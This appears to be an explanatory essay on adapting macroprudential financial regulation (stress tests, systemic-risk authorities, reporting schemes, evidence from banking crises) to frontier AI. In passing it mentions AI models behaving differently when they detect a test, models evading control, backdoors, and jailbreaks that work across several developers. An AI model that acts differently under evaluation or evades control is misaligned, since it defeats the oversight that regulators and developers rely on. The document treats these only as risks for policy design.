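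Unlike a recession, an attacker could also use a stress test's published results to choose a target. A hacker who read that 40 hospitals and their backups depended on one data centre would know where to strike. Publishing each bank's results calmed investors in 2009, but an AI regulator would often have to keep the details secret until participants had fixed the weaknesses. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the test was strict, though the regulator could publish the method and the number of failures.

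Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, so Nagaraj and Lee would choose scenarios by how much an attack would cost the attacker, not how often it has happened. A regulator might require a system to survive any attack that costs less than $5 million to develop. This is sensible, but better AI makes attacks cheaper, so the list of scenarios would quickly go out of date.

An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as in the research that Mehta cites. In a simulated market, a model that realised the money was imaginary might trade more recklessly or more cautiously than in a real one. The withdrawal exercise is less vulnerable to this problem because it mostly tests people, contracts and computing capacity. However, the substitute might detect the check on its mistakes, which is a reason to compare its results on past cases with those on real patients.

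### Can a few indicators replace a detailed test?

A large exercise is expensive, so a regulator would want a cheaper way to estimate risk between exercises. It could use a few indicators, such as how concentrated the market for models is and how many steps agents take between human checks. By Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.13, this estimate matches the result of a detailed test only if the indicators capture everything that affects that result.

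Let R be the risk found by the detailed test and x the set of indicators. The best estimate of R from the indicators is its average value among all cases with the same x. The variation in R then splits into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)]

The indicators explain the first part. The second part is the variation among cases with identical indicators, and the two tests always agree only if that variation is zero. For example, AI vendors' market shares don't show whether the vendors use the same cloud provider, but a detailed test would show that an outage could do far more damage if they do.

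Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with simulated data. When three indicators cover everything except a little random noise, they explain 95 per cent of the variation in the detailed result. When Nagaraj and Lee add a hidden cause of risk, the figure drops to 53 per cent. They argue that the gap is useful because it measures the risk that the indicators miss.

That is right if the detailed test is sound. But the theorem compares the indicators with the detailed test, not with the real world. If the organisers of the withdrawal exercise also forgot to ask about clouds, the two methods could agree closely and both be wrong. A regulator would also need to check the methods against real outages.

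Agents that fail together more often than expected may share a hidden weakness, pass faults to each other or copy each other's behaviour, and the failure totals can look the same in all three cases. To tell these causes apart, Nagaraj and Lee suggest changing which agents can communicate. If a company stops half its agents from messaging each other and those agents then fail together less often, communication was part of the cause.

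## Bodies that watch the whole system

Somebody has to run a system-wide stress test, keep the indicators up to date and act on the results. In finance, macroprudential authorities do this.

Such an authority needs a mandate for the whole system, because a supervisor whose job is to keep each bank sound may overlook a risk spread thinly over fifty banks. It also needs data from many firms in the same form, since no firm can see that its rivals have all made the same bet. Finally, it needs some power, because agencies are tempted to wait when the burden of a new rule is visible at once and nobody can point to the crisis it prevented. An authority that can't act by itself should at least be able to make other agencies explain why they have done nothing.

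### Four financial authorities compared

The United States has the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), and Britain has the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009, works worldwide.

| | Mandate | Data | Power to act | Power to make others explain |
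|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSOC | Threats to US financial stability | From its member agencies and a research office that can subpoena financial companies | Can designate financial companies | Agencies must follow a formal recommendation or explain within 90 days |
| FPC | Systemic risks to the UK financial system | From the Bank of England and other regulators | Sets the countercyclical buffer and can give regulators orders on some other tools | Regulators must follow a recommendation or explain |
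| ESRB | Systemic risks to the EU financial system | Mostly totals from other authorities, with data on single firms on request | None | Authorities must act or explain |
| FSB | Global financial stability | What its members agree to share | None | Members review each other, with no legal duty |

The FPC is the strongest of the four. In 2014 it told regulators to limit very large mortgages, those of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income, to 15 per cent of a lender's new mortgages. In July 2025 it asked them to let individual lenders exceed 15 per cent as long as the whole market did not. If two lenders are of equal size, and very large mortgages make up 20 per cent of one's new mortgages and 10 per cent of the other's, the first breaks the old limit but together they meet the new one. The new rule limits the system's total, which the large-exposures rule for banks does not do.

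The others depend more on persuasion, with mixed results. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not agree on reforms to money market funds, which had suffered a run after Lehman failed. FSOC published draft recommendations, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014. The ESRB warned eight countries about their housing markets in 2016, and three years later it thought six of them needed to do more.

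The FSB has no legal power of its own and relies on the powers of its members. When it puts a bank on the G-SIB list, national regulators impose the capital surcharge. It still has trouble seeing the whole system. The FSB (2026) lists gaps in data on investment funds and other nonbanks among the subjects its members discussed in June.

### What these authorities say about frontier AI

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. On 31 August 2026, he warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) of risks from frontier AI and of a disorderly fall in markets. His most immediate concern was cyberattacks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Financial firms should be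 able to rebuild their critical systems from bare machines after an attack.

In the letter, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, Bailey also raised the concern that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models. He asked governments to make safe release a priority.

The FSB's members met in Basel on 16 and 17 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), says they worried that AI companies and their backers had borrowed so much that some could default if revenue disappointed. It says they also worried that advanced models had raised the risks to the financial system. AI will be one of the FSB's priorities for 2027, and its work programme will be published early that year.

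In its report of 26 November, the Bank of England cited recent incidents as evidence that both single AI agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control. It also noted rapid progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Bank expects these developments to make cyber and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability.

Cecchetti and colleagues offer a more systematic account, based on their work for the ESRB's scientific advisers. They link five features of AI to the main sources of systemic risk in finance. The table shows some of these links.

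| Feature of AI | Sources of risk it can worsen | How |
|---|---|---|
| Few providers, and high barriers to new ones | Links between firms, lack of substitutes | Many firms depend on a provider they can't easily leave |
| Similar models | Common exposures, leverage | Firms react to a shock in the same way, which deepens it |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Links between firms, short-term funding | Indirect connections stay hidden until a crisis |
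| Excessive trust | Common exposures, short-term funding | Users follow a model blindly, then abandon it and rush to sell when it errs |
| Speed | Common exposures, links between firms | A chain of reactions is harder to stop |

The table lists mechanisms but does not show how likely each one is. Common exposures, links between firms and a lack of substitutes can arise in any industry, so a health regulator could look for them among hospitals. Leverage and short-term funding involve borrowed money, so they would be much less useful there.

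### Their powers over AI developers

None of the four authorities can order an AI developer to test, delay or withdraw a model. FSOC can designate only financial companies. The FPC can make recommendations to anyone, including a developer, but a private company can ignore them. The Bank of England can oversee technology suppliers that the Treasury designates, though OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. The ESRB can make recommendations to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, but only about risks to finance. The FSB (2026) was still considering what it could do about frontier AI "within its mandate and expertise".

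These authorities therefore mostly advise the customers of AI developers. In May 2026 the British Treasury, the Bank and the FCA judged that current models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and told firms to prepare, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In October the FSB completed its 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. A bank can use this advice to repair its software faster or keep better backups, but it has no say in whether a developer releases a model that makes attacks cheaper.

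Other parts of government have stronger powers and have used them without much of a plan. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House later put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The government acted quickly, but it had no public standard that companies could use to tell in advance which models it would stop.

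### Technoprudentialism

Ian Bremmer, the president of Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the first well-known proposal for an AI counterpart to these authorities in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. Eurasia Group defines "technoprudentialism" as identifying and reducing the risks that new technologies pose to global stability before they materialise, without stifling innovation. Its *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets out three bodies. A scientific panel would assess the state of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would monitor each other under an arms-control regime. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the FSB, would assess weaknesses across the world and coordinate national regulators when something went wrong.

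The panel is the only one of the three that exists in roughly the proposed form. Bremmer served on a UN advisory body whose interim report mentioned a "techno-prudential" model. In its 2024 final report, the body recommended a scientific panel and regular talks between governments, but decided against proposing an international AI agency for the time being. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel that can inform governments but does not supervise anyone.

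If governments had created a Geotechnology Stability Board, it would have had a harder job than the FSB. "Geopolitical stability" could include anything from election propaganda to a war over computer chips, so the board would have struggled to decide which data to collect. The FSB can also work without powers of its own because its members regulate banks at home. Few countries have a regulator with comparable power over AI developers, so the board would have had little to coordinate.

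### A clearinghouse for AI faults

Mehta first proposes a national government clearinghouse for reports about the models that developers use internally. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was evading control, security breaches, and hidden faults such as backdoors. The clearinghouse would sort the reports by severity and send them to expert groups with prepared responses.

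The macroprudential part is looking for the same problem at several companies. An alarm would go off if, for example, the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more companies within a set period. The clearinghouse would also track what the companies share, including training data, cloud providers, software tools and staff who move from one to another.

Waiting for a second report could waste a lot of time. Suppose a jailbreak works on the models of all five leading developers, and each has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it in any month. The chance that at least one discovers it in a given month is 67 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is 26 per cent. The clearinghouse would therefore do much better if it tried each serious jailbreak on every company's models as soon as the first report arrived. It would need access to those models, or a promise from the companies to run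 the test themselves.

In the United States, Mehta proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control agency receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate them. Neither can force companies to report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. The reports would cover developers' internal models, so they would not show how many hospitals depend on one model.

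### A self-regulatory body for developers

A second American proposal, to create a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has had more political support. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the SEC. Brokers that deal with the public have to join and fund it. In 2026 Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both called for a similar body for frontier AI. In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

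Thomas, who had proposed the idea in April, would make membership compulsory for any American developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. The body's staff would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if it was only for internal use. A fee on computing providers would pay for the body, which would need about $1 million a year for each top engineer. An agency built from part of CAISI would approve the body's rules, and could impose its own if the body did not act.

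Most of this is microprudential, because the staff would inspect one developer and test one model at a time. But the same staff would see inside every American frontier developer, so they could collect much of the data that Mehta's clearinghouse needs. Thomas would also set up a standing committee of safety officers from all the companies. Its members could compare faults if the law gave the body an explicit duty to look for shared ones.

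Without such a duty, members would have little incentive to address weaknesses they share. Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised, which works when one company has cut corners. But if all of them have the same weakness, a strict rule costs every member money and gives none an advantage, so they have a common interest in leaving the weakness alone.

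### Reporting standards and market prices

Any of these bodies would need reports it could add up. Suppose one developer reports 3 successful jailbreaks and another reports 40. The second developer's model may be easier to jailbreak, but the developer may also test harder or count every variation separately. Bank regulators avoid much of this confusion with common templates and definitions, which took them decades to develop. Mehta proposes a template for AI that officials would revise at least once a year, and immediately if a new danger appeared. Frequent changes would make it harder to compare reports from different years, but a fixed template would soon leave out important risks.

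Officials would also need enough expertise to check the reports. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that supervisors who depend on commercial AI tools could end up relying on the industry's own assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2007. They suggest that EU authorities pool their staff and computing resources, which would help small countries most.

Bank regulators can check their own judgement against market prices. Suppose it costs $3 a year to insure $100 of a bank's debt, and investors expect to recover $40 if the bank fails. The seller of the insurance would lose $60, so the price implies roughly a 5 per cent chance of failure that year (3 divided by 60). If the price doubles overnight, a regulator knows that something may be wrong. These prices gave no early warning in the first months of 2007, when insuring the debt of most large banks was still cheap, but they reacted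 within days once trouble began.

AI developers' risks have no such market price, as Mehta concedes. Even if traders insured every developer's debt, the price of that insurance would mostly reflect whether the developer could repay it. The price would rise if customers lost interest in a safe model, and might not move if a popular model gave subtly wrong medical advice and nobody had traced the errors to it. Premiums for accident insurance would be more informative, but insurers would also be guessing until they had a record of claims.

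### Trade secrets

Mehta would protect trade secrets by keeping model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports. This conflicts with the plan to find out whether two companies have trained on the same data. To do that, the clearinghouse has to know something about the data, which is among the things developers guard most closely.

One partial solution is for each company to turn its training documents into coded fingerprints and for the clearinghouse to publish only the percentage that matched. But slightly different copies of a document can have different fingerprints, and officials could still check whether a company had used a particular public document by fingerprinting it themselves. Starting with less sensitive facts, such as which cloud providers each developer uses, would be easier. The clearinghouse would also need strong security, because a list of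 jailbreaks that work on every leading model would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

### Capture by industry and abuse by the state

A regulator that depends on companies for information, staff or money may start to serve them. Mehta would require officials to wait before joining an AI developer and to disclose their private meetings with companies. Thomas relies more on who sits on the regulator's board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent members a majority of two or three seats.

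That majority is thin, because on a board of 22, ten industry members who vote together need only two of the twelve independents to win a vote. Under Thomas's rules, an independent candidate would also need the support of most of the industry members, to make sure that the industry respected the board. The industry members could therefore block anyone likely to be strict. The supervising agency's power to write its own rules is a better protection, provided the agency is willing to use it.

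But an agency with that much power can be dangerous too. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, demand backdoors or punish developers out of political favour. A voluntary scheme offers little protection, since a later government could make it compulsory. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, let companies challenge decisions in court and make the scheme expire unless legislators renewed it.

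The remedies conflict with each other. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas wants the private board to provide the independence that an agency no longer can. But the further the board is from the president, the more it depends on the companies. Courts and public reporting could restrain both the president and the companies. FSOC had to give its reasons in public, and MetLife could challenge them in court, whereas the restrictions on Fable 5 ended in private negotiations.

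### Rivalry between the United States and China

*New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Bailey's warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". The FSB at least gives rival governments a place to discuss them. 第一财经's *财政部副部长廖岷出席金融稳定理事会全体会议* (2026) reports that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, attended its November meeting and also met Bailey.

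AI governance seems unlikely to stand above geopolitics, although Eurasia Group hoped it could, as it thought macroprudential regulation largely did. A banking crisis in China would hurt American banks, so both countries gain from preventing it. A weakness in a Chinese AI model could also hurt Americans who use the model, but American intelligence agencies might prefer to exploit the weakness rather than report it. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Thomas would not let foreign developers vote on American rules or take part in secret tests of what models can do.

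International bank rules also began without universal agreement. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on joint capital standards, which they could have imposed on foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London. Japan and other countries accepted a common standard the next year. Mehta similarly thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a lot.

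Restricting market access is less effective for AI, because a company can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Thomas would allow American businesses to deploy such a model only if it was on a register of models that had passed the supervisor's tests. This would not require China's consent. It would reach hospitals and banks, which already answer to regulators, but it would not stop a determined individual from using an unregistered model.

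## What macroprudential regulation has achieved

Regulators have had most of these tools for more than a decade, long enough to ask whether they work. Banks now have far more capital than in 2007, but higher capital alone is a microprudential success. Kress and Zhang, two former Federal Reserve lawyers, think American regulators greatly overestimate how much they have done to protect the financial system as a whole.

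### Which rules are really macroprudential?

Kress and Zhang sort rules by their aims and assumptions, regardless of how strict the rules are. To count as macroprudential, a rule has to target risks that build up during a boom or arise from links and similarities between firms. It also has to account for shocks that start inside the financial system and for firms that react to each other.

| Verdict | US rules | Main reason |
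|---|---|---|
| Mostly microprudential | Stress tests, liquidity rules, supervision of designated nonbanks | They work by making one firm at a time safer |
| Partly macroprudential | G-SIB surcharge, countercyclical buffer, mortgage rules | They have the right aim but a weak design |
| Macroprudential | Limits on exposure to one counterparty, central clearing of derivatives | They act on the links between firms |

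The surcharge has a macroprudential aim, but the Federal Reserve assumed that a bank with twice the systemic importance score would do twice the damage if it failed. The Fed admitted that the damage probably grows faster than the score, which would make the largest banks' surcharges lower than its own reasoning requires.

The stress test assesses each bank separately and mainly sets that bank's capital requirement. In 2022, 12 of the 23 American banks tested got the minimum buffer of 2.5 per cent, the same as smaller banks that took no test. Kress and Zhang also cite two studies in which large banks became more alike after the tests began. AI developers who all trained their models to pass one published safety test could develop the same blind spots.

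Central clearing puts a clearing house between the two sides of a derivatives contract. If one side fails, the clearing house pays the other, using collateral and a fund to which all its members contribute. Members centrally cleared 15 per cent of swaps in 2007. By 2021 the figure was 78 per cent for interest rate swaps and 62 per cent for credit default swaps. However, many firms now depend on the clearing house, which makes it a weak point. A regulator who made hospitals reach every AI model through one shared gateway would create a similar one.

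Kress and Zhang would ideally give one American regulator responsibility for stability across all of finance. Since Congress is unlikely to agree, they also suggest changes that existing agencies could make. They would set the countercyclical buffer by formula, apply it to all of the country's nearly 5,000 banks instead of the 16 largest, and include fire sales and runs in stress tests. They also favour law professor Matthew Turk's proposal to raise capital requirements for every systemically important bank if any one fails the stress test, because the failure suggests that the rules are too weak. An AI regulator could similarly tighten safety standards for every leading developer if one developer's model met them but turned out to be dangerous.

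By these criteria, the extra testing hours and isolation that Mehta would require of large developers are mostly stricter versions of microprudential rules. Testing each new jailbreak on every company's models would count as macroprudential.

### The case for more capital and simpler rules

The best reply to Kress and Zhang is that enlarged microprudential rules may be what the system needs. The economist Anat Admati argues that every kind of contagion would weaken if each bank could absorb larger losses. She and Martin Hellwig have proposed capital of 20 to 30 per cent of total assets. A bank with 25 per cent capital could lose a fifth of its assets and remain solvent, so its creditors would have little reason to run. Andrew Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, adds that complicated rules are a poor answer to a complicated financial system, because complexity creates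 uncertainty.

Kress and Zhang answer with the case of Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune. Its contracts with several large banks paid it if certain shares rose and cost it money if they fell. Each bank bought the same shares to cover itself, so each looked safe on its own. In March 2021 one of the main shares fell by more than a quarter, and Archegos could not pay what it owed. The banks sold the shares at about the same time, which pushed prices down further, and together lost more than $10 billion, including $5.4 billion at Credit Suisse.

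The banks would not have learned from any capital requirement that they all relied on the same shares. But Archegos did not cause a financial crisis, and Credit Suisse survived for another two years after raising almost $2 billion. The case therefore also supports Admati's point that capital protects against dangers nobody has spotted. That argument is weaker for AI, because developers have no safeguard that, like capital, covers losses from any cause.

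### Studies of borrowing limits and capital requirements

Many countries limit how much people can borrow to buy a home. Under a loan-to-value limit of 80 per cent, the buyer of a £300,000 house can borrow at most £240,000. Other limits cap loan repayments as a share of income.

The effect of these limits is hard to measure because regulators tend to tighten them during booms. Suppose one country's limit cuts credit growth from 12 to 9 per cent, while credit grows by 5 per cent in a country with no boom and no limit. A simple comparison of the two countries would suggest that limits make lending grow faster.

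In *Digging Deeper*, Alam, Alter and colleagues (2019) collected policy changes in 134 countries from 1990 to 2016. For loan-to-value limits, they tried to compare cases in which regulators seemed equally likely to act. Restrictions on loans significantly reduced household credit and slightly reduced consumer spending. Doubling a cut in the loan-to-value limit less than doubled its effect.

*Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest review, combining 6,627 results from 58 papers. Tightening reduced credit, but its effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. It also reduced economic activity in the short term. Tightening generally had a clearer effect than loosening, which is disappointing because regulators are supposed to loosen these tools in a downturn. Most of the results treat every tightening as the same size, so they are a rough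 guide to how much a regulator should tighten.

*House price booms and policy choices* (Fell, 2026) reviewed 81 studies and also found that the tools have a clearer slowing effect on household credit than on house prices. It cites an earlier review in which raising capital requirements by 1 percentage point lowered annual credit growth by about 0.7 points. If the effect is proportional, a full countercyclical buffer of 2.5 per cent would slow annual credit growth in a boom from 10 per cent to a little over 8.

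These studies mostly measure whether people borrow less, and only a few test whether crises become rarer. *The real effects of borrower-based macroprudential policy* (van Bekkum et al., 2024) notes that there is little evidence even on whether the limits reduce defaults. Evidence on crises would take decades to collect. Suppose a country is normally in crisis one year in 43, and a tool halves that risk. If 50 countries used the tool for ten years, they would have about six crisis years between them instead of 12. Crises often hit many countries at once, so even that difference could be due to chance.

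An AI regulator could likewise measure whether a rule had made hospitals less dependent on a single model, long before it knew whether the rule had prevented a disaster. Rules for developers would be hard to study because the same few companies sell everywhere, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. It would be easier to study rules for users, since if half the states required hospitals to have a backup model two years before the others did, researchers could compare how the two groups of hospitals fared in the next outage.

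### Banks in March 2020

When the pandemic began, investors rushed to sell US government bonds. Large banks normally buy bonds during a sell-off and resell them later, but this time they held back, partly because of the leverage ratio, which required the largest American banks to have capital of 5 per cent of total assets to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. A bank with $52 billion of capital and $1 trillion of assets would have a ratio of 5.2 per cent. If it bought another $50 billion of bonds, its ratio would drop to 4.95 per cent, even though the bonds were among the safest assets in the world.

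The liquidity coverage ratio had a similar effect. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The rule allowed banks to use these reserves, and regulators urged them to, but banks feared that a lower published ratio would make them look weak. In one study that Kress and Zhang cite, the average bank instead increased its margin above the requirement by about 10 percentage points.

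No large American bank failed, although unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April 2020, above the 10 per cent peak in that year's severe stress scenario. Higher capital must have helped, but so did public support. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month, and Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package that helped people keep up their loan payments. Nobody can say how many banks would have survived without this help, so the episode is weak evidence that the new rules were sufficient.

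Several countries, including India and South Korea, temporarily lowered the liquidity requirement, which Kress and Zhang think is more convincing than asking banks to use their reserves. If a regulator required AI providers to keep spare computing power for emergencies, a provider might likewise refuse to release it for fear of a penalty or bad publicity. The regulator should therefore specify in advance when providers may release it.

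### Silicon Valley Bank

By the end of 2022, rising interest rates had left Silicon Valley Bank with about $15 billion of losses on its government-backed bonds. The bank did not yet have to recognise these losses, which were almost as large as its capital. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

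The bank had about $210 billion of assets, below the $250 billion threshold for the countercyclical buffer and the annual stress test. In 2018 Congress had raised the main threshold for stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, and regulators had then relaxed the liquidity rules for banks of this size. The Federal Reserve later estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets required under the old rule.

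Kress and Zhang blame the bank's failure on a lack of macroprudential oversight, which is only partly fair. The bank's accounts showed the losses and the uninsured deposits, so a supervisor looking only at that bank could have acted on them. The macroprudential failure was that regulators missed how many other banks had the same weaknesses. American banks together had about $620 billion in unrecognised losses, and depositors soon ran on other banks with large uninsured deposits. The government had to guarantee every deposit at two failed banks and offer emergency loans to other banks.

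A size threshold is a poor defence against this kind of common exposure, since ten $200 billion banks with the same weakness can do as much harm as one very large bank. The thresholds in American AI laws have the same gap, because small firms that all adapted the same open model would escape the top tier.

### Lending outside the banks

When rules make bank lending more expensive, borrowers can go elsewhere. Araujo and colleagues found significant evidence of such leakage to foreign banks and other lenders. They also found that the rules' effects were up to three times larger in studies of individual banks, firms or loans than in studies of whole economies. Leakage could explain part of the gap. If banks cut lending by £9 billion and other lenders provide £6 billion of it, total lending falls by only £3 billion.

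American mortgage lending has shifted towards nonbank companies, which made 39 per cent of new mortgages in 2008 and about two-thirds in 2022, according to FSOC. Regulation is only part of the reason, because better software also helped these companies grow. Nonbank lenders take no deposits and depend heavily on short-term loans from banks, so some of the risk returns to the banking system.

Strict rules for leading AI developers could similarly push customers towards smaller companies or open-weight models. A regulator would need to track which models people use outside the regulated group, or it could mistake a move to other models for a fall in risk.

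### Acting late and loosening early

Authorities are tempted to wait because the cost of a new rule is visible long before any benefit. If a crisis strikes one year in 43, an official with a four-year term has only about a 9 per cent chance of facing one. Doing nothing is therefore usually safer for the official, even when it is wrong for the country.

When Kress and Zhang wrote in 2024, the Federal Reserve had never raised its countercyclical buffer above zero, despite the long expansion of the 2010s. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in 2021 that the Fed doubted it could always succeed in "picking the exact right time to intervene". Setting the buffer by formula would reduce the temptation to wait, but the credit gap's false alarms are a reason to let officials override the formula.

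Rules also tend to loosen as people forget the last crisis. During President Trump's first term, his regulators weakened capital, liquidity and stress-test rules, particularly for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets. Kress and Zhang argue that calling the rules macroprudential made this easier, because the label led people to assume the system was already well protected.

Regulators have been loosening the rules again since 2025. In November of that year, US regulators cut the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks from a fixed 2 per cent of assets to half of each bank's Basel surcharge. A bank with a surcharge of 2 per cent now needs a leverage ratio of 4 per cent instead of 5. In December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the main kinds of bank capital from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. In 2026 the Federal Reserve softened its stress tests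 and proposed smaller surcharges, and FSOC proposed to make designation harder.

Some of these changes are defensible. The leverage ratio discouraged banks from buying government bonds in March 2020, so relaxing it could make the government bond market more stable. But regulators could have exempted the bonds from the ratio in emergencies, as they did in 2020, instead of lowering the requirement permanently.

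AI has not had a disaster on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis that would sustain support for regulating it. Mehta proposes that the reporting scheme should expire unless legislators renew it. This would limit abuse of power, but it would also make the scheme easiest to abolish after a few years without incident, even though the scheme might be what prevented incidents.

### Why past crises teach so little

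Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to help macroprudential authorities less than microprudential ones for several reasons, including the rarity of crises. Most of these reasons apply to human officials too. A supervisor of individual banks works with fairly stable rules and has many chances to correct small mistakes, while an official trying to prevent a systemic crisis learns only afterwards which data mattered.

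Warnings are also unreliable because crises are rare. Suppose an indicator gives a warning in 80 per cent of crisis years and 10 per cent of calm ones.

| | Years | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis years | 10 | 8 |
| Calm years | 420 | 42 |
| Total | 430 | 50 |

Only 8 of the 50 warnings are right. A regulator who acted on all of them would slow the economy needlessly 42 times and would soon struggle to persuade anyone.

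Firms also change their behaviour in response to rules, so a pattern in old data may disappear once a regulator relies on it. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) adds that nobody knows how firms and governments will react to extreme stress until it happens. There is also no record of the crises that regulators prevented, so nobody learns from them.

AI regulators have even less evidence. They can learn from past outages how quickly customers switch to a backup, but not how long a fault could go unnoticed in a model that still appears to work.

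The last difficulty is deciding what to protect. A bank supervisor can aim for a particular capital ratio, but American officials in 2008 could not decide whether to save Lehman or AIG from the goal of "financial stability" alone. Danielsson argues that in the worst crises nobody knows the practical objective beforehand. AI regulators can make some of these choices early, such as whether hospitals or banks get scarce computing power first, but they will probably have to make others during the emergency, when they learn which services have stopped.
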